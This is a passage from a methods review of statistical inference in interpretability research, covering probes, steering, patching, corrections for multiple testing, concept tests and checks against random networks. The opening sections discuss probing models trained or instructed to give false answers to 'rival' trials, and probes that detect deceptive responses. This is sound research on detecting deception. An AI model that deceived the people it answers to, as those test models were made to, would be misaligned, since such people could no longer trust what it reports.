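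AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

A Gemma-2-9B model that learned the game through rewards still contained information about the truth on rival trials, even though a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on those trials. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and a probe trained on both kinds of trials had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

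The result is 0.006 ± 0.005, where the second number is the standard deviation over three training runs of the language model. Jayabahu states that this is not a confidence interval. A 95% interval for the mean of the three runs would extend about 0.012 to each side, and it would still treat the test trials as fixed. The study did not keep exact counts of those trials, so it gives no intervals for individual results. Even a perfect interval would only have described the ranking precisely. It would not have shown which property the probe had learned.

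Accuracy on held-out ally trials doesn't establish which property a probe detects either. With Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe retrained for a new system prompt with one frozen from a reference prompt. Both were 100% accurate on ally trials with the new prompt, yet on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A researcher who retrained the probe for every prompt could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. The test data need to include cases where the candidate properties predict different labels, and comparisons between conditions should report results from both frozen and retrained probes.

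### Whether the model uses the information

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it at that point. In a supplementary analysis, Asad and colleagues trained probes that recognised deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, but found no evidence that this signal was active while the model generated them.

Jayabahu used steering to test directly whether the model uses the direction a probe finds. In the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along the direction that read the truth perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the tested layers and strengths. The exact confidence interval for 2 in 1,000 is 0.02% to 0.7%, which rules out a large effect of that intervention. This doesn't show that the model ignores the secret bit, because it could not have given the false answer on every tested rival trial without using the bit somewhere.

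A positive steering result can be just as hard to interpret. One experiment steered a model that followed a written instruction to deceive rivals. On rival trials with a true bit of 1, steering along the direction that predicted the truth better moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while steering along the direction trained on ally trials moved it between 16% and 93%. But the researcher added the same vector on every trial, so steering may have pushed the model towards answering "1" rather than towards telling the truth.

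Patching could distinguish these explanations. In each trial, the researcher would replace the component along the probe's direction with the one from a trial with the opposite bit and, separately as a control, with the one from another trial with the same bit. If the model uses that component to represent the bit, its answer should change after the first patch but not the second, whether the original bit is 0 or 1. The estimand is the difference between the proportions of answers that change after each patch, and its interval comes from the paired differences across trials.

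## Guarding against selection and false findings

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a setting that the researcher chose before seeing the results. But researchers often try many layers and strengths and report whichever worked best. Suppose a researcher tests a politeness direction at 30 layers and 8 strengths on the same 400 requests, which makes 240 tests. If steering has no effect anywhere, about 12 of the tests (5%) will give an interval that excludes zero.

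The largest of the 240 estimates will look impressive even though every true effect is zero. With a standard error of 2.3 points and independent tests, it averages about 6.5 points, and an estimate of that size has an ordinary 95% interval from about 2 to 11. The largest estimate's interval contains zero only if no estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, which has a probability of about 0.2%.

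Neighbouring layers and strengths usually give similar results on the same requests, so real tests of this kind are not independent. The expected number of false positives is still 12, but they come in clusters, so some studies have none and others have dozens. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.8, the interval around the largest estimate contains the true effect about 78% of the time.

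The same problem arises when a researcher chooses the direction, the token position or the judge by looking at the estimated effects. Choosing a layer by how accurately a probe classifies the training pairs does not cause it, as long as those pairs are separate from the test requests.

### Intervals for the best setting

The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one sample and test it on another. With only 400 requests, the researcher could use 200 for each. The smaller selection sample makes a mediocre choice more likely, but the interval is valid for whichever setting is chosen, and the estimate has no upward bias. New requests are often easy to collect, and testing on 400 new ones restores the original precision.

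A Bonferroni correction uses all the data both to choose a setting and to estimate its effect, and divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 240 settings, the rate for each test is 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, so the interval extends 3.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. If the best setting has an estimated effect of 8 points, the corrected interval runs from about −0.6 to 16.6. This correction is valid however the tests are correlated, but the estimate of 8 points is still likely to be too high. Splitting the sample in half gives a narrower interval than Bonferroni once there are more than about nine settings.

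Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary when the estimates are strongly correlated, because 240 similar tests offer fewer chances for a false positive than 240 unrelated ones. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use a max-t interval, which accounts for the correlation. For steering, the calculation would be as follows.

1. Compute the paired difference for every request at every setting.
2. Compute the correlation between each pair of settings across requests.
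3. Draw many sets of 240 normal random numbers with these correlations, and record the largest absolute value in each set.
4. Use the 95th percentile of those largest values as the multiplier.

With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of settings, the multiplier is about 3.0, and the interval around 8 points runs from about 1 to 15 points.

| Method | Half-width (points) | What the researcher needs |
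|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 4.5 | A setting chosen before seeing these results |
| Choose on 200 requests, test on the other 200 | 6.4 | No further choices after the test |
| Choose on 400 requests, test on 400 new ones | 4.5 | Twice as many requests |
| Max-t, if all correlations are 0.8 | 7.0 | Results for every setting tried |
| Bonferroni | 8.6 | The number of settings tried |

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues consider DML estimates from a fixed list of recipes for tuning the embedding. They prove that the max-t interval is valid for the target of the selected recipe, whatever rule is used to select it. In their study of product demand, the usual interval for the best of seven recipes was −1.165 to −1.092. The max-t interval was only about a sixth wider, at −1.171 to −1.086, and the Bonferroni interval was −1.179 to −1.078.

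They also prove that the usual interval is enough if nearly every repeated study would select the same recipe. They did not rely on this result because the runner-up's loss was only 0.007 higher, with a standard error of 0.018. The theorem assumes a fixed number of recipes and a growing sample, so it is less reassuring for 240 settings and 400 requests.

### Searching through thousands of features

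Some studies look for every concept that matters instead of one best setting. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and a dictionary may contain tens of thousands of them.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 features are related to compliance and a test at the 5% level detects all of them. About 495 of the other 9,900 will also be significant by chance, so about 83% of the findings will be false. A Bonferroni correction would make even one false finding unlikely, but it would miss many weaker effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. To limit it to 10%, the researcher sorts the p-values and keeps the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest p-value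 is at most 0.1 × k/10,000. If the 100 real effects have very small p-values, this gives about 111 findings, of which about 11 are false.

Selection would still make ordinary intervals for those 111 features unreliable. If the tests are independent, multiplying the standard error by about 3.5 keeps the expected share of intervals that miss their targets to 5%. A false discovery rate of 10% also does not mean that the most striking finding has a 90% chance of being real.

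*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) develops a method for analyzing texts from surveys and experiments. It records which of about 10,000 autoencoder features occur in each text, then tests every feature, for example by comparing treatment and control groups. Carlson proves that the method can limit the probability of k or more false findings even with far more features than texts. The researcher chooses k, and a larger k makes real effects easier to detect. The method also gives simultaneous confidence intervals and limits the probability that k or more of them miss the true value. An extension limits the probability that the share of false findings exceeds a chosen threshold, which is more useful for a single study than a limit on the average share over many studies.

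A feature has no name at first, so a language model describes it from examples. Carlson then tests the description on texts held out for that purpose. This test matters because a study can correctly detect a difference in a feature but attribute it to the wrong concept.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but contain no additional information about the sentiment label. A regression then predicts sentiment from both sets, and a feature is selected if its coefficient is sufficiently larger than its copy's. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 most active features in a 70-million-parameter model.

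The test may have missed weak associations, so this result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise. The guarantee also requires the correct distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximates with a normal distribution even though autoencoder features are often exactly zero. The paper also uses only one random set of copies. Even with perfect copies, the method would find features that help predict the sentiment label, but the model may not use those features.

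### Testing the importance of concepts by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether a classifier's predictions depend on a concept. They measure how strongly the concept is present in an image by projecting the image's activation onto a concept vector. There are three versions of the null hypothesis:

- Global: across images, the prediction is independent of the concept.
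- Conditional: the prediction is independent of the concept once the other concepts are known.
- Local: for a particular image, knowing how strongly the concept is present does not change the distribution of the prediction, given some of the other concepts.

The tests use the same kind of gambler as a betting confidence sequence. In the global test, the gambler looks at two images at a time and compares the real pairs of concept value and prediction with the pairs formed by swapping the concept values. If the concept and prediction are independent, the swapped pairs are just as likely as the real ones, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If they are related, the gambler can learn the pattern from earlier images and win. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when the gambler's wealth reaches 20 times the starting capital. The conditional test replaces the concept value with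 a random draw from its distribution given the other concepts.

When testing several concepts, Teneggi and Sulam raise the threshold to control the false discovery rate. For 20 concepts at a 5% rate, the first finding requires a wealth of 400, the second 200, the third 133, and so on. This controls the rate however the concepts are correlated.

In simulations with known answers, using 100 repetitions of up to 1,000 observations, the tests rejected true null hypotheses at a rate within the 5% limit. With so few repetitions, the standard error of that rate is about two percentage points, so the simulations could miss a true rate modestly above 5%. A test with a low false-positive rate can also fail to detect real effects. One version of the conditional test almost never rejected, even when the concept mattered, because its linear measure of similarity could not detect the relationship.

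Another experiment used a network trained to count coloured digits in an image. Its predicted number of red threes should be unrelated to the number of blue twos or purple sevens, and the global test's error rate stayed within its limit for both. But with only 100 images, the conditional test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the relevant green fives.

The results on real images are harder to judge. Teneggi and Sulam tested eight models on ten animal classes, using 20 attributes per class. Each animal has ten of its 20 attributes and lacks the other ten. They treated each method's ten highest-ranked attributes as important and compared them with the attributes the animal has. The F1 score was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for an older method based on a linear model. A random ranking would score 0.50, so the improvements over chance are small. The comparison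 also assumes that a model uses only attributes the animal has, which may not be true.

These tests detect dependence but do not measure its size. The prediction and the concept value come from the same activation, so they will seldom be exactly independent, and with enough images the global test may flag almost any concept. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly the gambler wins, which gives some indication of strength but is not an effect in percentage points. The error guarantee for the conditional and local tests also depends on how well the researcher can estimate the distributions those tests sample from.

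### What methods find in random networks

Even a correct test against chance can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they used standard analyses without correcting for multiple tests, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.

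The paper reproduces this with BERT, using random weights. It correlates summaries of each layer's activations with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. Without a correction, some correlations are significant at the 5% level. A correction should remove these, but a probe on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance, because the network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and some of those words reveal sentiment.

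The paper therefore recommends running the whole method on randomised networks as well as the trained one. If T is the result of interest, such as probe accuracy, and B is the number of randomised networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with a result of at least T)/(B + 1).

This test is valid for any number of randomised networks, but with 20 the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. To reach significance at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers, a researcher would need at least 239 randomised networks. The paper used 100 in each of three probing experiments.

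| Property | Trained model | Result against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer is significantly better, though later layers come closer |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | The last layers are clearly better |

In the sentiment experiment, the probe did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but its accuracy is not good evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment. This doesn't prove that training contributed nothing, since 1,000 reviews may be too few to detect a small improvement in the later layers.

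The third experiment randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location. It therefore tested what the later layers add to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would test what training adds overall. The right choice depends on which of these effects the researcher is making a claim about.

Similar comparisons have cast doubt on common measures of autoencoder quality. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe each feature and tested whether the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomised models, even though the features differed in an important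 way. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in randomised models mostly still responded to only one or a few.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the language model intact and either fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or restricted how far they could move from those values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. However, one of the three baselines is less random than it sounds, because it only keeps each direction's cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. That still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, which is a very strong resemblance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

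Comparing a probe with one trained on a random, untrained network can show how much of its accuracy is possible without training the network, which a confidence interval cannot. For example, the interval for Kumar and colleagues' advice-model probe lies far above the 33% that guessing would give, which rules out chance, but a probe on an untrained network that received the same text might achieve some of that accuracy too.

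*Dead Salmons* also points out that different circuits can reproduce the same outputs, a problem that neither intervals nor random networks solve. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A or only B always reproduces the output, so more inputs would not distinguish the two circuits, but interventions would. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1. This rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A, so the correct explanation includes both units.

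### Testing coverage directly

Researchers can rarely check whether their confidence intervals contain the true effect as often as claimed, because they don't know the true effect. With a language model, they can often compute it almost exactly. For the 400-request example, the check would work as follows.

1. Collect a pool of perhaps 20,000 requests of the same kind and run each one with and without steering. The average difference has a standard error of about 0.3 points, small enough to treat it as the true effect.
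2. Draw 400 requests at random from the pool.
3. Apply the whole pipeline to them, including any choice of layer or strength, and compute the interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 500 times and count how often the interval contains the true effect.

If the true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a result of 92% would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. A pipeline with 93% coverage would go undetected about half the time, and 2,000 repetitions would detect such a small shortfall more reliably. Counting the misses on each side is also useful. If nearly all the intervals miss on the same side, the estimate is probably biased, and a larger standard error would only hide the problem.

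When the pipeline selects a setting, the true effect in each repetition is the effect of the selected setting in the whole pool. If the researcher stores the answer for every request and setting, further repetitions take almost no compute. With 240 settings and 20,000 requests, though, this requires generating 4.8 million answers. The test takes much less compute with a smaller grid, or with an outcome that the researcher can read from a single token's logits.

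Each repetition must redraw everything the claim covers. If the claim is about politeness directions in general, each repetition needs new training pairs and a new direction. The true value is then the average effect of such directions, and the average of the 500 estimates is within about 0.2 points of it. The interval in the earlier example, which left out the variation between retrained directions, would fail this test because only about 385 of 500 such intervals would contain the average.

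Researchers can test DML in a similar way on an artificial log. They run a polite and a plain version of each request, then keep only one of the two, keeping the polite version more often for homework than for medication. They then apply DML to the incomplete log and compare its estimate with the true effect, calculated from the full set of pairs. This shows whether the embedding and the nuisance functions can handle confounding by topic, although it can't show whether a real log has hidden confounders.

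A coverage test also misses any error that affects the pool and the samples equally. If the judge labels courteous refusals as compliance, the "true" effect is wrong by the same amount as the estimates, and coverage still looks perfect.

### Placebo concepts and randomised checks

A placebo test replaces the real concept with a meaningless one. For a steering direction, the researcher can randomly swap the polite and plain labels within each training pair, train a new direction, and repeat the rest of the analysis. Averaging pairs with swapped labels makes the new direction much shorter, so the researcher has to rescale it to the length of the real one. Otherwise, the placebo will have a smaller effect simply because it changes the activations less.

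Almost any change to the activations may alter some answers, so a placebo direction can have a real effect, and an interval that excludes zero for one placebo is not necessarily wrong. A better test compares the real direction with many placebos, using the same formula as for randomised networks. If the real direction has a larger effect than each of 99 placebos, the p-value is 0.01. Each placebo must go through the same search over layers and strengths as the real direction, or the comparison will favour the real one.

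For an effect estimated from a log, a placebo concept should have an effect of exactly zero. The researcher should give each request a random placebo label, with a probability equal to the request's estimated propensity to be polite. The placebo then has the same relationship to the controls as real politeness but no effect on compliance. Over many such placebos, about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. A much higher share means that the adjustment is failing even though the controls contain all the placebo's confounders. Shuffling the labels across the whole log would make the test too easy, because it would also remove the relationship between politeness and topic.

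If the model can still be run, a randomised experiment can test the adjusted estimate for the real concept, provided it targets the same estimand. For a slope on a politeness coordinate with the rest of the activation held fixed, the closest experiment is to steer along that coordinate at the same layer and token positions, on the same kind of requests. The steps should stay within the naturally occurring range, because a straight line that fits ordinary requests may not hold under strong steering. Rewording the requests would not test this slope, because it estimates the total effect.

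The researcher should compute an interval for the difference between the two estimates instead of checking whether their intervals overlap. Suppose the adjusted estimate is 4 points with a standard error of 1.0, and steering by an equivalent amount on a separate sample gives 7 points with a standard error of 1.2. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of √(1.0² + 1.2²), or about 1.6, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1. This interval includes zero, but it also allows for a bias larger than the adjusted estimate. To claim that the methods agree to within 2 points, the researcher would need enough data for the whole interval to lie between −2 and 2.
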